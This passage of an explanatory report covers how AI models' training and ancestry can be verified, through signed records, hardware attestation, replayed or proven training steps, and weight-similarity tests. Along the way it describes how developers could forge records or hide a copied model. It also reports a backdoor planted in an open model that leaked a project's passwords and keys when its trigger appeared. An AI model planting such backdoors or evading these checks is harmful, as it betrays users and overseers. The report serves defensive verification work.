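If the contractor later makes a 4-bit copy, the contractor needs a second record that lists 7c1e…9a04 as the parent and the copy's hash as the output. This is the easiest link to check, because the insurer can repeat the conversion if the contractor uses a repeatable program like Solberg's.

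The OMS format can't hold such a chain yet. Maruseac explained in July 2026 that each signature file can carry only one claim, so a model with a long history might come with tens of extra files. The group plans a second version that puts all the claims in one file. An early idea was to write one signed claim per line, but then someone could delete a line, such as a bad test result, without invalidating the other claims. A signature over the complete list would reveal the deletion, but each new claim would require signing the list again.

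A company that keeps such records for all its models can also use them to find every model that descends from an outdated or poisoned dataset. Tools such as GUAC, another OpenSSF project, can run this search.

### Claims, bills of materials and C2PA

CoSAI sorts claims about models into three types. An integrity claim gives the model's hash. A provenance claim adds the process and inputs that produced the model. A property claim covers anything else, such as a test score. Each claim ends with the identity of whoever makes it. The contractor's record is a provenance claim, and the manifest that OMS signs is an integrity claim.

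A bill of materials is a list of the components in a product. Software companies use these lists to find out, for example, which of their programs contain a faulty library. The two main formats are SPDX, an international standard, and CycloneDX. In CoSAI's terms, a bill of materials mixes provenance with properties, but the list alone doesn't establish who vouches for it. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* notes that SPDX version 2.3 files carry no signature, so an attacker can edit everything in them, including the checksums.

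The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) originally wrote its standard to record where photographs and videos come from. The standard attaches a signed manifest to a file, and the manifest lists earlier files as "ingredients", each with its hash. For a fine-tuned model, the ingredients are the base model and the fine-tuning data.

| Record | Main contents | Parent model | Signature |
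|---|---|---|---|
| OMS | Paths and hashes of files | Planned for version 2 | Built in |
| Training claim of Tan and colleagues | Data, code, environment, settings, hardware, run | No separate field | Added with Sigstore |
| SPDX 2.3 | Components of a product, with checksums | An entry in the list | None |
| CycloneDX, as Tan and colleagues use it | File format, embedded code, scan and test results, permissions needed | An entry in the list | Added with Sigstore |
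| C2PA | Signed statements about a file and its ingredients | An ingredient with its hash | Built in |

The formats overlap, and a company could combine them by signing a bill of materials that contains the root hash from an OMS manifest. CoSAI considered SPDX and C2PA for the manifest but found that both do more than a model signature needs, so it recommends OMS. The reasoning is sound for the narrow job of signing files, though Maruseac, who edited CoSAI's paper, also helped create OMS.

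C2PA's guidance is more useful for models with complicated ancestry. Many people fine-tune a model by training a LoRA adapter, a small add-on that works only with its base model. Under the guidance, a record can treat the adapter as a fine-tuned model with the base as an ingredient, or treat the two as separate models that produce the output together. The first option is shorter, but a reader has to know that an adapter can't run alone. C2PA also suggests giving each released checkpoint its own record, with the previous checkpoint and the training data as ingredients. Readers can then trace later versions back to the checkpoint they share.

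The same format can describe a model's output. A record for a claims letter could contain the letter's hash, the prompt and a link to the model's own record. As with any signed receipt, readers would still have to trust that the provider recorded this information accurately.

### A true signature on a false record

The contractor could mix 500 letters from another insurer into the training data, or start from a different model because it was cheaper to train, and still sign the record in the table. The signature, the hashes and the log entry would all pass, and the engineer would read harmless code that the contractor never ran. Repeating the training wouldn't show whether the record was true, because two runs that both follow it give different weights.

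A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true. CoSAI acknowledges this and recommends the "claimant model", in which the consumer decides whose claims to believe, checks the signatures, and trusts a signer less if a claim turns out to be false. This works well when false claims are discovered, but a false training record may never be discovered. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) warns that a developer may describe a model as trained from scratch when it's really a modified copy of someone else's. The model's record would then list no parent model, and nothing in it would look wrong.

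Signing is still worthwhile because the contractor can't later deny what it claimed, which matters if the insurer sues, and a third party can't forge a record in the contractor's name.

A record can be accurate even when the model it describes is dangerous. Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. When the altered model ran as a coding assistant and encountered its trigger, it disclosed a project's passwords and keys. An accurate record of that training run would list the dataset, and a verifier could confirm the dataset's hash without learning that the data was poisoned.

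Developers often refuse to show their training data. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a commitment that lets a developer prove that a particular item is or isn't in the training set without revealing the rest. A simple way to prove absence is to sort the items' hashes, build a Merkle tree over them and open the two adjacent hashes between which the missing one would fall. However, outsiders could use those two hashes to test guesses about the data. The proposal therefore uses a verifiable random function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the secret key, though the key's owner can prove that each one is correct.

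A novelist could use such a proof to ask whether a developer trained on a certain book. But the proof covers only the set the developer committed to, and nothing shows that the developer trained only on that set. If each item is a whole text, changing a single comma makes a different item, so the developer could train on a nearly identical copy and still truthfully prove that the exact file is absent.

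### Letting the machine write the record

The contractor can lie because it fills in the record itself. Hardware attestation offers a way to have the training machine fill it in. AICert, which the Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security released in July 2024, does this with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). This is a security chip, found in most servers, that stores hashes in special registers. Software can add to a register but can't erase what is already there. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* describes the process:

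1. The software rents a virtual machine on a cloud service and starts a fixed, public system image. The TPM records a hash of each layer of software as it loads.
2. The software downloads the base model, the training code and the data, and adds their hashes to one register.
3. It fine-tunes the model with Axolotl, an open-source training program.
4. It hashes the finished weights and adds the result to another register.
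5. The TPM signs a report of all the registers, which becomes the model's certificate.

Now the contractor can't list one dataset and train on another, because the measured software hashes the files it uses. A verifier's software compares the start-up registers with known values, but the user has to compare the hashes of the inputs and the finished weights by hand, according to Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules*. Some of the input hashes use SHA-1, an older function for which researchers have constructed two different files with the same hash. A dishonest contractor could in principle prepare a clean dataset and a poisoned one with the same SHA-1 hash, so SHA-256 would be a better choice throughout.

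According to Mithril Security's documentation, the certificate shows only that certain code ran on certain data, and someone else has to examine both. Aguirre and Millet's claim that the verifier can confirm that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoors is too strong, and they also say that the project doesn't yet detect poisoned data.

AICert was a proof of concept that could certify fine-tuning but not training from scratch. It worked only on Microsoft's Azure cloud and with publicly downloadable data, so the insurer couldn't have used it with its confidential letters. No outsider had audited it, and Aguirre and Millet give no timings. A TPM doesn't isolate or encrypt the machine's memory as a trusted execution environment does, so the user has to trust the cloud company not to interfere during training.

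Intel's researchers addressed some of these problems with a prototype called Atlas. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, run each stage of a model's life, from data preparation to deployment, inside a trusted execution environment that uses Intel TDX. At each stage, Atlas hashes everything that goes in and comes out, records what the program did, and signs the record with a key generated inside the protected environment. The record also contains the hash of the record for each input, which forms a chain:

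$$R_k = \mathrm{Sign}\big(\text{inputs}_k,\ \text{process}_k,\ \text{outputs}_k,\ H(R_{k-1})\big),$$

where *R*ₖ is the record of stage *k*, simplified here to a single earlier record. Nobody can rewrite an early stage without changing the hash in every later one. The prototype writes its records in C2PA's format and stores them in an extended version of Rekor.

A verifier first checks the signatures and compares the hashes with known good values. It then checks the hardware evidence for each stage and follows the chain back as far as its own rules require. Data can stay private because outsiders see only the hashes.

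Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning BERT, a small language model from 2018, and a reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance. Training took less than 8% longer with Atlas, mostly because of the time spent generating records. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and reusing earlier results cut it by up to half. They call these tests preliminary and don't report results for each model separately, so the 8% is only a rough estimate. It is weak evidence of the overhead for a model with hundreds of billions of weights trained on thousands of GPUs, and they left support for training across many machines for future work.

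The prototype's hardware evidence also covers only the CPU, while most training happens on GPUs. Spoczynski and colleagues say that closing this gap would require confidential GPU computing. Judging by Asad and Grunseid's measurements, that would slow training more than Atlas's record-keeping does.

Atlas is meant to catch dishonest model developers as well as dishonest cloud companies, but its threat model excludes physical attacks such as DDRop, which a developer could carry out in its own data centre.

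A contractor could also cheat without attacking the hardware. It could train a model elsewhere, on data it had no right to use, and bring the result into Atlas as its starting weights. Atlas would record every later stage correctly, but the chain would lead back only to the hash of a model with no recorded history. To catch this, the insurer would need to reject any chain that doesn't lead back to a release it recognises.

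## Checking the training computation

A signed record shows the insurer what its contractor claims to have done to the approved model. To verify the claim, someone has to check the training itself, which is much harder than checking a reply.

Training repeats one operation thousands or millions of times. In each step, the trainer runs a batch of examples through the model, measures how wrong its predictions are, and works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. It then shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error:

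$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,\nabla L(W_t, B_t),$$

where *W*ₜ stands for the weights after *t* steps, *B*ₜ for the batch, *L* for the error and *η* for the size of the shift. Most trainers also keep running averages from earlier steps, called the optimiser state, and the next step needs these as well.

A provider can commit to its weights once and prove millions of replies against that commitment, but a training run replaces its weights at every step. The backward pass adds about two matrix multiplications for each one in the forward pass. Rounding differences also build up, because each step starts from the previous step's weights. A trainer usually wants to keep its data secret as well as its weights.

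The largest training runs take weeks on thousands of chips. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang estimate that a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes roughly ten million GPU-hours. They cite estimates that a GPU silently gets a calculation wrong once every 10,000 to 100,000 hours, so even an honest run of that size would contain 100 to 1,000 errors.

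### Replaying parts of a run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a way to check a run without repeating all of it:

1. Every *k* steps, the trainer saves a checkpoint. It also records which examples went into each batch, their hashes, and settings such as the learning rate.
2. It encrypts this log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it.
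3. The verifier checks where the starting weights came from.
4. It measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and picks the largest moves in each pass through the data.
5. For each of these, it loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the *k* steps on the recorded batches, and measures how far its result is from the trainer's next checkpoint.
6. It accepts the log if every distance is below a set tolerance.

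Suppose the contractor trained on 32 letters per step. Two passes over 40,000 letters take 2,500 steps, and saving every 100 steps produces 25 checkpoints. For a model with 70 billion weights, those checkpoints take up 3.5 terabytes. The run lasted about six and a half hours, so replaying five of the 25 segments on similar hardware would take about 80 minutes.

The segments have to be short because rounding differences accumulate. Jia and colleagues trained a small image classifier, ResNet-20, then repeated the whole run with the same starting weights and batches. The two resulting models were about 95% as far apart as two models trained independently. When they repeated only one step at a time, the distance was 0.1% of that between independently trained models. Saving one checkpoint per pass through the data, which many trainers do anyway, kept the distance well below that between unrelated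 models.

A verifier must also check the starting weights. Otherwise a thief could fine-tune a stolen model for a few steps, log those steps honestly, and claim that the stolen weights were a random initialization that happened to be good. Jia and colleagues require either a proof for the starting weights or a statistical test that they look random. The test flagged ResNet-20 after an average of seven training steps and the larger ResNet-50 after one, when both were still barely better than guessing.

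### Why the tolerance was a weakness

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much computing as honest training. Later researchers found forgeries that take less, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024). The test's tolerance has to be wide enough to accept honest training on a different GPU, so it also accepts other weights that are equally close. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that passing the test shows only that the next checkpoint is plausible. A forger needs a series of plausible checkpoints, and may find one with less work than real training takes.

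A verifier that always replays the largest moves is also predictable. Choosing segments at random would fix that, but the tolerance would still be a problem. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) noted that no version yet had a formal security guarantee.

In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud added another kind of evidence with a method called proof-of-training-data. A language model temporarily predicts a text better just after training on it, so the verifier can test saved checkpoints on the logged batches and check whether these improvements appear in the order given in the log. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), the method resists several known forgeries but depends on this temporary improvement, which may not always occur.

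### Making two GPUs agree exactly

Srivastava and colleagues removed the tolerance by making different GPUs produce identical weights. The trainer computes in 64-bit precision and rounds each layer's result to 32 bits, which removes most of the differences. They can remain when a number falls close to a rounding boundary. For example, if both sides round to two decimal places, the trainer's 0.12499 becomes 0.12 while the auditor's 0.12501 becomes 0.13, and their models diverge from then on.

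To prevent this, the trainer logs which way it rounded each number near a rounding boundary, and the auditor rounds the same way. For other numbers, the trainer logs "ignore" and the auditor rounds normally. If the trainer has 0.12001 and the auditor has 0.11999, for example, both round to 0.12. The trainer rounded down, but an auditor who copied that direction would get 0.11.

The trainer also puts the hashes of its checkpoints into a Merkle tree. An auditor repeats the run, using the rounding log, and builds its own tree. If the roots differ, refereed delegation settles the dispute, and a judge needs to repeat only the interval between two checkpoints.

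Srivastava and colleagues tested this on three types of NVIDIA GPU. They trained ResNet-50, with 23 million weights, from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2, with 117 million. Every pair of GPU types produced identical weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

The rounding log for ResNet-50 came to 96 megabytes per step, so the full run of about 78,000 steps would produce 7.5 terabytes, while the model itself fits in 100 megabytes. The auditor needed only about 25 of the logged choices per step, but the trainer can't tell in advance which ones.

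The log also lets the trainer cheat to some extent, by choosing rounding directions that favour a result it wants. Srivastava and colleagues reply that every such model still comes from the agreed data and settings. They also found that the models differed less than models trained on the same data in a different order. This is a reasonable answer because the insurer would accept any order, but they leave a full analysis for later.

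The remaining objection is that the auditor needs the data, the weights and enough compute to repeat the entire run. The method also doesn't yet work for training spread across many machines.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, avoid the second run. The trainer's own machine spot-checks its work during training, and the verifier only has to read the resulting file. A recording program runs alongside the training code and does the following at every step:

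1. It records a short fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the optimiser state, and hashes of the batch.
2. After the step, it records the fingerprint of the new weights and the hash of the new optimiser state.
3. It derives a random number from everything recorded so far. With a probability of 1%, this number selects the step for checking.
4. If so, the program restores the old weights and state and reruns the step on the recorded batch, using a sealed copy of the update code. It compares the fingerprint, the whole optimiser state and one weight chosen at random.
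5. It signs the record, which includes a hash of the previous record, and then replaces its signing key.

The trainer can't limit its cheating to unchecked steps, because the random number that selects which steps to check depends on results the trainer has already recorded. The rerun uses the same hardware, so the numbers should match bit for bit, and a forger has no error tolerance to exploit.

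The verifier receives the file of records, which Liu and Sharma call a tape, together with the starting weights and the finished model. It confirms that every step begins where the last one ended, that the checks passed, and that the finished model's fingerprint is on the tape. If the trainer ran an extra step without recording it, two neighbouring fingerprints wouldn't match. The sealed update code is also limited in size, because a trainer could otherwise hide a dataset inside it.

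#### The provenance sketch

The fingerprint of the weights has to be fast enough to compute at every step. Liu and Sharma use a sketch, which replaces each row of a weight matrix with a few weighted sums. Suppose a row is (3, 5, 2) and the sketch records only its total, 10. Changing any one number changes the total, so a cheat who wants to keep it at 10 has to alter at least two, for example by changing the row to (4, 4, 2).

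The real sketch multiplies each row by a fixed random matrix *Q* with *l* columns, which gives *l* sums instead of one. If *δ* is the change to a row, then

$$\delta Q = 0 \ \text{ and }\ \delta \neq 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \delta \text{ has at least } l+1 \text{ nonzero entries}.$$

If a row has 4,096 numbers and its sketch has 41 sums, a change must alter at least 42 of the numbers to stay hidden. The more numbers it alters, the more likely the random one-weight comparison is to check one of them.

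#### What the checks can catch

An ordinary cheat, such as adding undeclared examples to a batch, changes both the sketch and the optimiser state, so any check of that step will reveal it.

The chance of detection is calculated the same way as for recomputed replies. When the program checks 1% of steps, it has a 95% chance of detecting 300 dishonest steps and a 26% chance of detecting 30. Suppose the contractor slips in 500 letters from another insurer. The chance of detection is 99.3% if it spreads them over 500 steps, but only 15% if it packs them into 16 steps of 32 letters. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection for any attack large enough to poison a model, but they spread their attacks evenly over the run. For a run as short as the contractor's, the insurer should ask for more checks. Checking 20% of steps would raise the chance of detecting the packed letters to 97%, but would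 mean rerunning a fifth of the steps.

Liu and Sharma also prove a very weak bound for the worst case, where a cheat designs a change that the sketch can't detect and leaves the optimiser state unchanged. In a model with two billion weights, only about one check in 50 million would catch a hidden change to 42 of them, and the program checks only one step in a hundred.

The argument that such attacks would fail therefore rests on experiments. Liu and Sharma tried to alter a 100-million-weight model using only changes that the sketch shouldn't register. They couldn't noticeably change its behaviour on chosen texts without also making it worse on ordinary training text, and the sketch still detected every attempt shown in their plots. This is good evidence that a casual cheat would fail, though a better attack may exist.

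#### Showing that a text was not used

The tape also holds a hash of every short run of tokens in every batch. The run length is adjustable, and Liu and Sharma's sample code uses 32 tokens. To find out whether a model trained on a particular chapter, a verifier hashes each 32-token run in the chapter and looks for matches on the tape.

If the trainer could use text without recording it, finding no match would mean little. The commitment that Meiklejohn and colleagues proposed has this gap. Here, the random reruns give evidence that only the recorded batches changed the weights, so a text that isn't on the tape probably wasn't used.

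Changing one comma affects only the stretches that contain it, and the rest of the chapter still matches. But a paraphrase or translation would match nowhere, so the claim covers only the wording. Anyone with the tape can also use it to test guesses about private data, so the insurer should not publish a tape made from claims letters.

#### Cost and trust

For a model with 2.02 billion weights split over two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The verifier reads the tape in one pass on a single CPU core. In the same tests, proof-of-training-data often missed added examples, because a model can remember its declared data normally while also learning from other data.

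The main weakness is that the recording program runs on the trainer's machine. The proofs assume that the trainer can't tamper with the program or take its signing key. The fast version protects both by obfuscating the program, or scrambling it so that it is hard to analyze. A trainer who extracted the key could forge any tape.

Liu and Sharma had an AI agent, Kimi K3, attack the system for eight hours. The attack failed, but they haven't commissioned a professional audit, and a determined trainer would have months to look for a weakness. For now, the system seems well suited to the public leaderboard that Liu and Sharma built with it, where researchers can show which data they trained on. It offers much less protection against a company or state with a strong reason to cheat.

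### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

With a zero-knowledge proof, a verifier doesn't need to trust a program on the trainer's machine, and the data and weights can stay secret. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presented Kaizen, which updates a proof after each training step, so the trainer doesn't have to fix the number of steps in advance. Earlier systems mostly handled very simple models.

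Kaizen needed 22 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier with ten million weights and a batch of 16 images, according to Srivastava and colleagues. One pass through a standard set of 50,000 images takes 3,125 such steps, so proving it would take about 48 days. The work of proving every step also grows in proportion to the length of the run, as Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out.

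Fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter is easier to prove, because the large base model stays fixed. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, describe a system that commits to the training data and its licences, proves that each batch came from the committed data, and proves each update. It can also enforce quotas, such as a limit on how much one source contributes. A final proof of 4 to 6 megabytes covers the whole run, and a verifier checks it in under 200 milliseconds.

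Each step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove. At that speed, proving the contractor's 2,500 steps would take 12 to 22 hours, which the insurer could accept for a run it orders once. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that another system, VeriLoRA, took about 250 seconds per step for a 13-billion-weight model. At that rate, the same run would take about a week to prove.

### A design for the largest runs

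In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to verify the training of the largest models from scratch. Their main audience is regulators. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to identify models that may pose systemic risk, but regulators depend on developers to report the total.

The design proves only a random sample of the run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one full step of a 405-billion-weight model would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps would therefore cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the training budget they assume.

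Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to the model's architecture, its data and its starting weights. During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results per layer at every step. Taps on the network cables hash what the servers send each other, much as in Cankaya's proposal. There are three types of proof:

- A genesis proof comes before the main run. The auditor picks random examples from the committed data, and the developer proves that it carried out one full training step on them as specified.
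- A step proof covers part of a step that the auditor chooses during or after the run. The auditor picks one intermediate result and 4,605 random entries in it, and the developer proves that they are right. If at least 1% of the entries were wrong, the chance of missing them all would be about 10⁻²⁰.
- An ex-ante attestation sets a limit in advance, such as a maximum number of operations. Every step proof carries a running total, and the developer can't produce a valid proof once the total passes the limit.

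The proofs cover the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic. Freivalds' check doesn't work there because its two sides round differently, so the design checks individual entries instead. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a mix of about 10,000 small checks and ten full-step proofs would cost $326,000, or 0.3% of the training budget.

The larger overhead is the slowdown in training, and the goal is to keep it to a single-digit percentage. The table separates what each research team measured from what it projects or assumes.

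| System | Measured | Projected or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Identical weights on three GPU types, for up to 117 million weights; training 1.2–1.4 times as long | At least one auditor is honest |
| Liu and Sharma | Up to 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs; at most 1.19 times as long | Nobody can extract the signing key |
| Kaizen | 22 minutes per step for 10 million weights | — |
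| Akgül and colleagues | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step, adapters only | — |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Repeatable arithmetic slows training by 1.6–8.2%, for 7 billion weights on eight GPUs | Hashing adds 0.5–1.5%; total slowdown of 2–10% for 405 billion weights; proof of concept in about 36 months |

The measured 1.6% is for sequences of 2,048 tokens and the 8.2% is for sequences of 8,192, so longer sequences could exceed the single-digit target. Many large runs also split each layer between the GPUs in a server. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that forcing repeatable results in this setup cut the speed of the links between GPUs by at least 64%, and recovering that speed would require custom software. Their hashing figure assumes a better program than their prototype, which added 1.6–3.3%.

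Their estimate of 36 months would put a working proof of concept in mid-2029. They expect special verification chips to take six to ten years. Thirteen problems have to be solved first:

- Three concern the proofs: finding a shortcut for checking floating-point matrix products, making each multiplication cheaper to prove, and proving a full backward pass.
- Two concern the chips: making the backward pass of attention repeatable with a slowdown under 5%, and describing the rounding of each GPU type.
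- Four concern independent evidence: building an open network tap that is fast enough, matching network traffic to the model's numbers, observing traffic inside a server, and telling hardware errors from cheating.
- Three would extend the design to mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres.
- One is a tool that turns ordinary training code into the specification that the proofs use.

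Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the backward pass the riskiest part of their protocol. Nobody has yet proved a backward pass in native floating point for a complete language model, even one with only a million weights, and a fundamental obstacle to doing so would force them to redesign the protocol. So despite the paper's title, the claim that the design is possible is still partly a prediction. The first version also leaves out mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, which many of the strongest current models depend on.

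### Training outside the declared run

Even if all thirteen problems were solved and the contractor delivered a perfect proof, the proof would show only that a declared procedure turned certain starting weights into certain final weights. It would not cover training done before or after that procedure.

As with Atlas's records, a developer could train first on undeclared data and then prove only the second stage, an example given in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*. If the model is supposed to start from random weights, the verifier can rule this out by supplying the random seed. A fine-tuned model needs a proof for each of its ancestors, back to a random start. The insurer's approved model has no such proof, so the insurer can confirm only that the contractor started from the published release.

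A verifier who gets the final model can easily detect training done after the run that the proof covers, because the model's hash won't match the one in the proof. But a regulator may never see the model that a developer uses internally. The developer could copy the finished weights to another data centre and keep training there, and the proof would still be valid.

Inside the monitored data centre, some kinds of under-reporting are easier to catch. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that if a developer secretly trains on twice the declared data, checking seven random inputs exposes it with 99% probability. With 10% extra data, reaching the same probability takes 49 checks. The network taps can also reveal extra training steps by counting the exchanges between servers.

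An undeclared model can also influence a declared run through the training data. A developer could use a secret model to write millions of training texts, then commit to those texts and train on them exactly as declared. Every proof would pass without revealing that the secret model wrote the texts.

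## Inferring a model's ancestry when no record exists

Every proof of training relies on something the developer did during the run, such as publishing a commitment or saving checkpoints. Many released models have no such record. Suppose a start-up offers the insurer a claims model it says it trained from scratch, but the developer of the open model the insurer approved earlier says the start-up made it by altering that model's weights. Neither company has signed a record linking a model to its parent, and comparing hashes doesn't help because one more training step changes a model's hash. The only evidence left is the two sets of weights or, if the start-up sells access without releasing its weights, the two models' replies.

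A developer can build on someone else's weights in several ways. Fine-tuning usually changes them only a little. Pruning deletes some and keeps the rest, and merging averages the weights of two models. Upcycling copies an ordinary model's layers into a larger mixture-of-experts model and continues the training. In distillation, the trainer instead starts from random weights and teaches a new "student" model to imitate another model's outputs. Copying weights and imitating outputs may each break a rule, but probably not the same one, so it matters whether a test can tell them apart.

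### Comparing two sets of weights

The simplest test lines up the two models' weights and computes their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical weights and close to 0 for unrelated ones. A thief can defeat this test by reordering the weights, which need not change the model's replies. Inside each block, a matrix *W*ᵢₙ expands the hidden state into a longer list of numbers, and another matrix *W*ₒᵤₜ later shrinks it back. Reordering the longer list doesn't affect the result as long as both matrices use the new order. When *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) shuffled four public fine-tuned models this way, cosine similarity lost more than 93% of its signal.

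They get around the shuffle by multiplying the two matrices together:

$$M = W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}} = (W_{\text{out}}P^{\top})(P\,W_{\text{in}}),$$

where *P* is any reordering. The reordering cancels out, so the thief's copy has the same *M* as the original.

Training builds up a strong diagonal in *M* in almost any model, so independently trained models also tend to share this pattern. Each block adds its result to the hidden state it received, so it only has to learn a correction. Thakur and Khoury suggest that the diagonal forms because the two matrices learn from the same error signal, so their small changes line up and accumulate, but they call this explanation plausible, not proven. In their experiments, the pattern disappeared when blocks no longer added their input back, and it became 68% weaker when they swapped error signals between blocks. A test based on the diagonal pattern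 alone scored 0.417, where 0.5 is guessing.

The residual signature is what remains of *M* after subtracting the shared part, which is the average of the diagonal:

$$R = M - \frac{\mathrm{tr}(M)}{d}\,I,$$

where tr(*M*) is the sum of the diagonal, *d* the length of the hidden state and *I* the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Take two unrelated models with

$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}-3&1\\2&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_2=\begin{pmatrix}-2&0\\1&-4\end{pmatrix}.$$

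Their cosine similarity is 0.68, which looks like a family resemblance. The diagonals average −2 and −3, and subtracting those averages gives

$$R_1=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad R_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

whose similarity is exactly 0. In real models the spurious similarity is much smaller to begin with. Thakur and Khoury measured 0.027 between unrelated models before the subtraction and 0.0015 after it.

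The test computes a signature for every block, matches the blocks of the two models and averages the similarities. The table shows the scores for small language models with about 30 million weights.

| Relation to the original model | Pairs | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded to 8 or 6 bits | 6 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| LoRA adapter merged in | 3 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Fine-tuned for one pass through the data | 3 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
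| Pruned by 30–70% | 9 | 0.937 | 0.855 |
| Student distilled from it | 3 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Trained independently | 21 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

No unrelated model scored above 0.004, so the scores of related and unrelated models don't overlap. In a separate test on very small networks, a model's weights were averaged with an unrelated model's, and the score rose with the first model's share of the mixture.

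They also compared Llama-2-7B with ten public models of the same shape. Two fine-tuned descendants scored above 0.99. CodeLlama, which had a lot of further training on code, scored 0.336, and none of the seven independent models scored above 0.0004. The gap is large, but ten models are a small sample.

The start-up could also train its copy to lower the score. On small networks, lowering the score to the level of unrelated models made the copy only 1.5% worse, a loss a thief might well accept. Pushing the score reliably below that level on these networks made the copy 12% worse. The test also requires both models to have the same number of layers and the same hidden-state length, so it can't be used on many pruned or enlarged copies.

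### Matching the vocabulary tables

Zhang (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, presents a test called MDIR that can handle models of different sizes. It starts with the table that turns tokens into hidden states, which has a row for each token and a column for each number in the hidden state. MDIR finds the rotation that best maps one model's table onto the other's, then looks for the reordering of columns closest to that rotation. The agreement *c* between the two can be at most *n*, the number of columns. For unrelated models, the chance of seeing agreement this high is roughly at most

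$$p \le n!\; e^{-c^2/2}.$$

The factor *n*! is needed because the test picks the best of *n*! possible reorderings, and one may fit fairly well by luck. With 896 columns, *c* has to exceed about 102 to count as evidence.

Zhang tried this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, after discarding its vocabulary table and training a new one with a different tokenizer. After 1.6 billion tokens of training, *c* was 94.5 and the test detected no relationship. After 3.3 billion it was 179.6, which gives a *p* of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰, and after 4.8 billion the test matched all 896 columns correctly. Changing the tokenizer doesn't hide a copy for long, because the new table has to fit the old layers.

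MDIR can also show how someone made the copy. It found that SOLAR-10.7B consists of the first 24 layers of Mistral-7B followed by the last 24, which matches SOLAR's report. It also identified which layers of Llama-3.1-8B each of the 16 layers in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B came from.

A tiny *p* rules out coincidence, but models trained separately can still match if they share a starting point. Zhang trained four models from two random seeds on two datasets. Models with the same seed matched even though their data differed, and models with different seeds didn't match even when their data was the same. Models from two honest developers might therefore look related if the developers used the same software, model shape and seed.

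Neither test shows which model came first. For that, the insurer would need other evidence, such as release dates or a dated commitment.

### Activations and family trees

REEF compares activations instead of weights. It runs the same texts through both models and checks whether texts that produce similar activations in one model also do so in the other. Shuffling the weights doesn't affect the comparison. But models trained on similar text can develop similar activations independently. Zhang found that REEF scored some pairs of layers in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B above 0.9, although the two models have no known connection. These scores are for individual layers, not whole models, but they show that a high score alone is weak evidence of shared ancestry.

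*AttnDiff* (2026) compares models' attention patterns. It gave three fine-tuned versions of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, similarity scores of 0.98 to 0.99. The experiment included no unrelated mixture-of-experts models, so it doesn't show how high one would score.

MoTHer, by Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, tries to recover a family tree of models. It treats checkpoints with similar weights as close relatives and infers which is the parent from how many extreme values the weights contain, a number that tends to drift during training. Thakur and Khoury note that the method needs a collection of checkpoints. It is therefore better suited to a site like Hugging Face, which hosts thousands of related models, than to a dispute over two models.

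### Tests that need only replies

If the start-up sells access but keeps its weights private, the developer can compare what the two models write. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, do this by counting how often two models choose the same next token:

1. Pick a few thousand random, unfinished texts whose next word is hard to guess. "To be or not to" would be useless, since almost any model continues it with "be".
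2. Give them to the suspect model, the claimed parent and several control models that are certainly not ancestors of the suspect.
3. Compute *μ*, the share of texts on which the suspect and the claimed parent choose the same token, and *μᵢ*, the same share for each control.
4. For each control, test the null hypothesis that *μ* ≤ *μᵢ*, meaning that the suspect is no closer to the claimed parent than to that control.
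5. Report a match only if the data reject every one of these hypotheses.

Each test compares two proportions measured on *T* texts:

$$z = \frac{\mu-\mu_i}{\sqrt{2\,\bar\mu\,(1-\bar\mu)/T}},$$

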